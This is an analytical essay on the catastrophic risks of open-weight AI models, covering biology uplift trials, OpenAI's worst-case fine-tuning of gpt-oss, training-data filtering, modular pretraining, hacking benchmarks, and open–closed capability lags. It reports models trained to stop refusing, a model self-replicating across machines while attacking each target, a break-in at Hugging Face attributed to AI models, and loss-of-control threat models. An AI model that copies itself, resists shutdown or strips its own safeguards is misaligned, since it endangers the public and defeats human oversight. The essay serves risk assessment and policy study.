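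The risk may not have risen fivefold, because people who thought the milestone was years away may have imagined it arriving with many other abilities. The survey also doesn't specify how many people each epidemic would kill. An extra 1.2% annual chance of an epidemic means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year if each one kills just over 100,000 people, and 360,000 if each is as deadly as COVID.

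The best evidence on whether good answers from AI help beginners do laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading closed models of the time. Those models had their misuse filters switched off, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for open models without safeguards. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

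This result surprised forecasters, whose median prediction for the AI group had been 27%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing it, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise that estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

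The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline suggests. Because so few people in either group finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

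If AI helped beginners so little because they lacked manual skill, better models might not change much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had ended up with the right pieces and a method that could work.

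Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so the manual work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared, though the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could easily have a different result.

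Reflection ran a smaller test with current open models before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but twenty people are too few to support that, and the test had no comparison group using only the internet. The typical score of zero is also not very reassuring, because the concern is about the rare person who succeeds. One participant using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined points.

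Less reassuringly, the same report found that ten of the 13 open models refused at most 35.9% of the high-risk biology requests Reflection put to them. With most of these models, an attacker would often get an answer without having to remove any safeguards.

In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, written for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, Michael Frank argues that these fears are misplaced. He says the main obstacles to biological attacks are the difficulty of getting expertise, a laboratory, equipment and materials, the screening of DNA orders, and the risk of detection, and that text from a language model removes none of them. He adds that closed models can produce much of the same text, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the US government does. He wants Congress to strengthen biosecurity directly.

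Frank's weakest point is the one about expertise. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. Closed and open models also differ in oversight, even when both can produce the same text. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research and Anthropic blocked them. No company would have noticed if they had run an open model on their own machines.

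His point about screening is much stronger. Greenblatt agrees with it, and thinks that serious checks on DNA orders and customers could eliminate most of the risk at this level of ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts who assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza put the risk at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept frontier models closed and well protected against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA screening. The summary gives only one figure for these measures combined, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from closing the weights.

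The number of attackers is at least as uncertain as their skill. Scott Alexander notes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median death toll of the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero. A commenter similarly objected to Greenblatt that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods available to them. Greenblatt accepted that this reduces the risk substantially, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify his low probabilities. That seems right, but the evidence is compatible with both 100,000 expected deaths a year and a small fraction of that.

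### The capabilities that would reverse the conclusion

Greenblatt refused to advocate release, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He wrote that a company publishing such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He also thought that people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against these releases, because they would be using their political influence to stop something that probably helps them. He wanted them to press companies to test models properly, tell the truth about the results and keep their promises.

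His view reverses once models can replicate themselves and survive unaided, or can speed up algorithmic progress in AI by about 1.5 times. He is less sure about models that significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons, but expects releasing them to be harmful too.

By late 2026, open models had made partial progress toward self-replication. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the abilities this requires as rudimentary, and existing systems as unable to combine them in a sustained way. In May, Air and colleagues showed an open model combining several of them. Given a single instruction, it copied itself through a chain of machines in four countries in under three hours, with each copy attacking the next target.

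However, each target had one easy flaw and no defences, and the researchers had told the model what to do. Greenblatt's threshold requires a model that can also obtain computers in the real world and keep running while people try to shut it down, which the experiment did not test.

The other two thresholds are harder to check. Testing a model alone can't show whether it speeds up AI research by half, because that depends on how fast a whole research effort moves with and without it. For weapons research, the closest evidence in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is a set of advanced biology questions. Kimi K3 answered 47.9% correctly, and 14% is enough to beat the average biologist with a doctorate. That score shows research-level knowledge, but the questions don't test the other skills that research requires.

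Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for both biological weapons and loss of control. The rating is weak evidence about whether Beam has passed Greenblatt's thresholds, because it means that Beam adds no material danger compared with similar open models. If those models had already passed a threshold, Beam could pass it too and still be rated "Limited".

Some developers have also stopped treating self-replication as a reason to withhold a model. Air and colleagues report that in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards under its safety policy, and that OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects releases. Both companies mainly offer closed models, which they can still switch off after release. But a developer of open models that copied their policies would have no rule requiring it to withhold a model because the model could replicate itself.

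### Loss of control in open models

Greenblatt's position works only if releases stop at the right time. He thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to continue once models became that capable, so he saw little need to campaign for a stop. If they do keep releasing them, the early releases he tolerates lead to later ones he considers harmful.

A February 2026 essay gives reasons to doubt that they will stop. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, which appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that nobody has a plan for keeping powerful open models under control, though it calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and doesn't support regulating open models today. Anthropic's defences may keep Claude in check, but they don't restrain an open model that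 thousands of strangers run, many without precautions.

Many researchers expect dangerous behaviour to appear first in the more capable closed models, giving the world enough warning to stop the release of open ones. Scott Alexander relies on a version of this argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He puts closed models' lead at about six months and argues that, if the closed systems are aligned, they can use that time to warn people and prepare.

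The same LessWrong author had already argued against this reasoning in 2025, in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*. A company that sees a warning sign may keep it secret. If the company discloses it, experts may disagree about whether it is serious, as they did about early studies of models that deceived their developers. Even if most developers then stop publishing model weights, the risk stays roughly the same if one continues. Governments would have to intervene within months, and they have not committed to doing so.

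Events in 2026 only partly support this pessimism. The break-in at Hugging Face became public, so secrecy did not prevent that warning. The response was less encouraging, because OpenAI, whose models had carried out the break-in, was among the companies that asked the government that summer to leave open models unrestricted.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, has a different reason for not worrying much about open models. In an online exchange quoted in the February essay, he told its author that a minor laboratory might publish a model in 2028 equivalent to the best one of February 2027. By then, he expected "an army of superintelligences" to be at work in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, they would probably discover any terrorists using the open model to build a biological weapon. If they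 missed some, they would know how to limit the damage. He added that he was not confident of this.

The author replies that this amounts to worldwide surveillance, backed by military force, of most people who use open models. *AI 2027* doesn't mention such a system. Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" also leaves out open models, and it argues that some uses of AI for mass surveillance should count as crimes against humanity. No country could easily impose such a system on the others. The timing is also doubtful, because AI help with biological weapons already exists in an early form and the superintelligences that are supposed to guard against it don't exist.

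The objection is weaker for biology than for loss of control. A bioterrorist has to obtain physical materials, and a supplier can check a DNA order without knowing what is on the customer's computer. An AI that spreads by itself needs only computers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of machines that nobody monitors. Finding every copy would require monitoring computers everywhere. A government able to do that would have the kind of lasting power that many supporters of open weights fear.

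Kokotajlo's answer also assumes that people still control the stronger closed systems. If those systems had escaped control, they would have no reason to protect anyone from an open model. Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%.

A worldwide ban on possessing open models would need heavy surveillance too, as the LessWrong author acknowledges, since decades of enforcement have not stopped people from sharing pirated films. Preventing a release is far less intrusive, because few developers can train a model near the frontier and a government can inspect a few companies without monitoring everyone who owns a server. But the government has to act before the weights are out, so it needs to know by then whether the model has crossed a threshold.

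## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, and safeguards meant to survive release

A developer that wants to know before release whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold has to modify the model as a hostile user would and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how.

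Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how misleading refusal rates can be. The test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it to comply and to do better at biology, it outscored the experts.

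### How OpenAI played the attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

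OpenAI trained the biology version on specialist questions and on finding information with a web browser. It trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tracks the risk that models will improve themselves, but Wallace and colleagues left this risk out of the test because they judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that way and doubted that a little extra training would change this.

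This attacker is far more skilled than the novices OpenAI worries about in biology, but testing against one still makes sense because a single expert can modify a model and publish the result for every novice to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails appeared after the release.

OpenAI compared the retrained models with its own closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It chose o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger precautions. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

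| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge for making biological threats | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |
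| Average of four outside biology tests | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both zero | Not compared |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, partnered with OpenAI on the four outside tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, was among the groups that commented on the study.

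The hacking results were more reassuring than the biology results. Extra training barely improved the model's score on professional hacking puzzles, a gain small enough to be chance. On five simulated networks, four of them easy, the model never completed an attack without hints. It mostly failed for general reasons: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker might be able to fail that often while searching public code for flaws, but would probably get caught doing so inside a live network.

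### From "adds little" to "safe to release"

OpenAI judged the release acceptable for two reasons. The retrained model was on the whole no more capable than o3, which was below the "High" level. It was also at most slightly more capable than other open models, so the release would add little risk.

The first reason depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below a threshold the company had written itself. Others were less sure, including Greenblatt, who thought o3 might already meet Anthropic's similar threshold for biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. The retrained gpt-oss, which matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, may therefore have been only a little below OpenAI's threshold.

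The second reason depends on which models are already public. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Wallace and colleagues correctly note that this makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. But the baseline also rises whenever somebody publishes a better model. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so even the comparisons within this study use different baselines.

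Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. Either company could have cited gpt-oss as proof that its own model added little risk. Wallace and colleagues recognized that such small increases can add up, and advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

That makes the comparison with a fixed danger level the more important of OpenAI's two reasons, and outsiders were less able to check it than the other. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more tests, so the testing was not a formality. But Özcan and colleagues object that the company decided under its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio could measure the model and METR could comment on the study, but neither could have stopped OpenAI from publishing the weights.

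The decision itself was reasonable, at least for hacking. If experts with a large budget can't train a model to break into an easy simulated network, the model is very unlikely to carry out a serious attack by itself. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. His claim is too pessimistic about a model this weak.

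Krueger's warning applies much better to strong models, whose developers have less reason for confidence because the models do well on most tests. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission, also from February 2026, that extensive testing could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level, and said that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods.

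Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. This would make it easier to see what a good result rules out. OpenAI, for example, specified its attacker's skill and budget, but did not test an attacker who also had the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting those documents back might have made the model more dangerous.

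### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data protects a model more durably than refusals do. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had little effect. This is only weak evidence against filtering, because a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

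The joint experiment by EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford was a much better test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and each trained on 550 billion tokens, but the text was filtered differently.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats, such as "pathogen", and about 92% of documents contained too few to need further review. A small language model then read the remaining documents and removed those that looked dangerous but kept ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

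The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability elsewhere. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this attack, whereas attackers had consistently undone earlier defences of open models within several hundred steps or fewer.

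The experiment also showed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. This is a serious weakness because most of the improvement in OpenAI's retrained biology model came from removing refusals and adding the web browser, and an attacker could give a filtered model the same browser. O'Brien and colleagues found that another defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against such attacks. But no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

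The attack was also small compared with what a rich attacker could afford. It used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the models' original training text. If a frontier model cost $100 million to train, an attacker with $1 million could spend 1% of that on retraining, about 18 times as large a share. The models were also weak. Even the unfiltered one got only about half the questions right on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter. The researchers tested the models only on single questions, not long tasks.

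Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems that cover the whole life of an open model, from choosing its training data to tracing copies after release. They conclude that filtering a whole field of science out of the training data seems to work better than filtering out a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxic language. They don't know whether bigger models, which learn more from each document, would need much stricter filters. A capable model might also infer the missing knowledge from harmless documents.

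Casper and colleagues also write that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A defence can therefore only increase the amount of retraining an attack requires, and should be judged by how large that increase is. O'Brien and colleagues increased it considerably, but only for a small model and against an attacker with fairly limited resources.

### Modules that the developer can keep back

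Filtering training data takes the same knowledge away from everyone. A model that knows little virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a vaccine researcher. A developer could train one model on virology data and another without it, but at the frontier a second training run is extremely expensive.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both from a single training run. The researchers, most of them at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core of the network learns from it only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, the core learns, sometimes with a random module switched on so that it learns to work with or without one. Most of the specialist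 knowledge ends up in the module, so the developer can remove that knowledge by deleting the module.

They scored each model by how much ordinary training it would take to predict text on a subject equally well. A score of 1 matches a model trained normally on everything, and 0.6 matches that same model 60% of the way through its training. In a first experiment with children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic when its module was present and 0.61 when the module was removed. A model that had never seen stories on that topic scored 0.65, so removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. Neither removal nor filtering brought the score close to zero, probably because stories on different topics share most of their language.

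Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Removing a module again worked about as well as filtering. It was also much harder to reverse than unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more of the removed ability, while their other abilities declined little. The method also worked far better than filtering when many sensitive documents were unlabeled, as is likely in real web text.

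In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic cites this work as a promising way to make open models safer. Roland and colleagues mainly had in mind a developer that serves different customers from one model. For an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the model, because anyone who received them could switch them on.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects to modular schemes of this kind because holding back some of the parameters undermines the purpose of publishing weights. The objection holds for users who need the missing part, such as a vaccine laboratory that wants the virology module. If the developer gave the laboratory a copy, the copy could leak, and if the developer kept the module on its own machines, the laboratory would lose the privacy that makes open models attractive. But most users don't need virology and would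 lose almost nothing.

The evidence on security is more limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing abilities with only about half a million tokens of text, 1/600 as much as O'Brien and colleagues used. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover part of what they removed. Their largest model was also tiny by current standards, with less than 1/500 as many parameters as Kimi K3. And they measured how well a model predicts papers about cybersecurity, not how well it can break into a computer.

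### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of a frontier-scale open model. According to the Kimi launch post, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. As Moonshot added training, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general data and security tasks in the last stage of training. It removed both from the version it meant to publish, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

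Moonshot then measured the difference on an in-house test. The model received the source code of a program, such as the Linux kernel, with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint. It had three attempts to write an attack that could run any code, with the program's usual protections switched on. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the published version on 81%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

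With the security material, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Removing that material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which might discourage an attacker with only one chance. But most attackers can try again, and a model that succeeds four times out of five is still very useful to them.

According to Maier, Moonshot said that open weights should not advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not claim to have made the model harmless, but argued that defenders also benefit from access, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro would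 have scored higher than that with the security material, but scored lower without it.

This is the same relative reasoning OpenAI used for gpt-oss, with closed models added to the baseline. It gives defenders some time but sets no level of ability at which Moonshot would stop publishing. If closed models keep improving, the rule allows open ones to follow them indefinitely.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, and on December 8 UK AISI published an outside test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. K3.1 Pro was the first open model to do about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. On one range, a small company network with up-to-date machines and antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten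 attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to say which is better. Neither model completed a harder range called Zero Energy.

The test gives Moonshot's claim some support, since K3.1 Pro's weights appeared about five months after Mythos 5, and Anthropic had a more capable model by then. But it also shows how little protection remained. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ran as released, while Mythos 5 had its safeguards switched off. K3.1 Pro still refused no requests, so an attacker would not have had to remove any safeguards. A successful attack cost about $42.

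UK AISI's result can't show how much the missing security material mattered, because that would require testing the 90.5% version too. Moonshot could give outside testers access to that version without publishing it. The result also doesn't show the worst case, because the testers used the model as Moonshot released it. An attacker who trained the released model further on security tasks might recover some or all of the missing 9.5 points.

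### Whether open models can be made safe

A developer can't stop anyone from retraining a published model, as people who say that open models can't be made safe point out. Retraining can easily restore answers that the model was trained to withhold, but teaching it a dangerous subject absent from its training data takes more text, money and skill, which some attackers won't have.

How much it helps to remove dangerous material from the training data depends on the subject. Dangerous biology is a small part of the data, and most customers would not notice if it were missing. Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work, because someone who can understand a large program and fix its flaws can often exploit them too. Casper and colleagues listed this overlap as an open question. Moonshot's model kept most of its gain in hacking ability after the company removed the security material,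 which suggests a discouraging answer.

Moonshot's experiment was only a partial test of filtering, however. It started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and removed material only from the later stages of training. A developer that filtered from the beginning might do better, but its model would probably be worse at programming, and few companies would want to sell such a model.

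In biology, O'Brien and colleagues attacked a small filtered model with a modest amount of text, while OpenAI attacked a large, lightly filtered one with a generous budget. A developer could supply the missing evidence by filtering a frontier model thoroughly, then attacking it with millions of dollars of retraining, a web browser and the documents left out of its training data. If novices gained little from the resulting model, that would be a much better reason to publish the weights than a comparison with recently released models. If they gained a lot, the developer could still withhold the weights.

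A leading open model would probably do worryingly well on the same test of hacking ability, since K3.1 Pro already does well without any retraining. Developers who want to publish such models can still delay release until defenders have used equally capable closed models to find and repair flaws. The protection this gives depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones and how quickly defenders use the time.

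## Whether attackers would soon have an open equivalent of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Opus 4.6, the company's latest public model, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

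Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company funded $100 million of use so that members could repair their software before a similar model became widely available.

Anthropic could not control when attackers would get an open equivalent of Claude Mythos. *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* warned that no leading developer of open models seemed to take safety nearly as seriously as the frontier laboratories. Greenblatt, quoted in *Quick thoughts about Mythos*, expected great damage if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in February or if it published them in April.

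Some sceptics thought that open models could already do much of what Mythos did. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites an experiment by security expert Stanislav Fort in which eight cheap open models all found a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. But one of Newport's readers pointed out that Fort's company had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, while Mythos had to search whole programs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that finding a flaw is also a different skill from building a working exploit.

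Independent tests suggest the jump was real. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert answered the warnings that month in his newsletter, Interconnects. He expected open models to reproduce a new ability 6 to 18 months after a closed laboratory first had it. He called this delay a "total blessing" because it gives people time to watch what the best models do while useful open models continue to exist.

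He also doubted that many attackers could run an open Mythos, because they would need the weights, software that lets the model use tools, and many chips. He estimated that leading closed models had perhaps 3 to 5 trillion parameters and the largest open ones about 1 trillion. Mythos Preview cost five times as much to use as Opus, so he guessed that it had around 8 trillion parameters, about twice as many as those leading models. Running it would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He stressed that these numbers were rough. He expected the release of such a model to give the best attackers better tools, but not to give every teenager with internet access a hugely destructive weapon.

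Lambert thought defenders could benefit too. Organisations could adapt a strong open model to find flaws in their own software, and outsiders could judge the danger more easily if they could study a model close to Mythos. He objected to relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure. He also argued that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology to countries that kept building them.

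He conceded, however, that the threat to computer systems seemed far more tangible than earlier fears about biology, and that it might make publishing text models above some level of ability "morally grey". He also expected open models to stay fairly close to the frontier in programming, because developers can train on large amounts of public code. If hacking ability comes mostly from programming ability, as he guessed, the delay would be shortest for hacking, the ability that matters most here.

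Lambert therefore wanted to measure whether open models were really keeping up in cybersecurity with a lag of six to nine months, and he wanted an independent assessment of how much Mythos and Glasswing had changed security in practice. If open models were keeping up and Glasswing was not helping enough, he was willing to consider monitoring, and if needed regulating, cybersecurity ability specifically.

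### How UK AISI computed the lag

In July, UK AISI published its first measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It tested an open model, looked for the leading closed model that had performed about as well, and compared their release dates. For example, an open model released in June that performs like a closed model released in February would have a lag of four months.

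The institute used 70 separate tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, breaking encryption and attacking a website. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security. Twenty-five suit people with one to three years of security experience, 19 suit people with three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

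UK AISI also ran the models on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. Each model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score was the average number of steps it completed.

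| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None: worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

UK AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but that figure describes GLM-5.2, not DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out. The institute gave the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also couldn't tell whether models stalled, as GLM-5.2 did at around step 11, because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

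Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months, so a lag of 4 to 7 months left defenders less time. But closed models were also improving faster, so the shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean open models were catching up in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete at 8 months in a November 2025 estimate and 4.7 months in a February 2026 one. At the slower rate, a model 6 to 10 months behind can handle tasks 42% to 59% as long as the frontier model can. At the faster rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks 36% to 55% as long (for example, 2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55). This suggests that the gap in ability hardly changed, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates cover overlapping periods.

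UK AISI did little elicitation, and its range, The Last Ones, was easier to attack than a real company because it has no active defenders, no security software of the kind a well-run company would use, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The missing defenses affect estimates of the lag between open and closed models less than estimates of absolute danger, because both kinds of model attacked the same network.

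The most important limit is that GLM-5.2 had matched models from November and February, before the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. UK AISI said its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Adding 4 to 7 months to April would put an open equivalent between August and November, but only if the jump was no harder to copy than earlier progress.

### What the measurements mean for Lambert's argument

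UK AISI's lag is shorter than Lambert's 6 to 18 months, partly because they start counting at different points. Lambert counted from when a laboratory had the ability internally, and UK AISI from when the company released the model. Greenblatt's remark about publishing Mythos in February implies that Anthropic had it by then, perhaps two months before the announcement. The data are therefore strong evidence against a delay of 18 months, but not against one of six or seven. Lambert shortened his estimate in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, he put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating.

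Lambert's estimate of $10,000 a day for 100 chips is much less reassuring when compared with the price of an attempted attack. An attacker doesn't have to rent all the chips, because a hosting company divides them among many customers and charges each for the tokens they use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $10,000 could therefore buy about 217 runs with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro.

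Attackers who want to avoid a host's monitoring still need their own hardware, but perhaps far less than Lambert assumed. Kimi K3 fits on a single server with eight chips. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a smaller version of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. jyn writes in *A year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings could run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night.

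In July, UK AISI could only work out the cost of an attempt. An attacker would care more about the cost of a successful attack, and later figures are closer to that. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40, the French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports. In UK AISI's December test, a successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts on one range, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each completed attack cost about $140.

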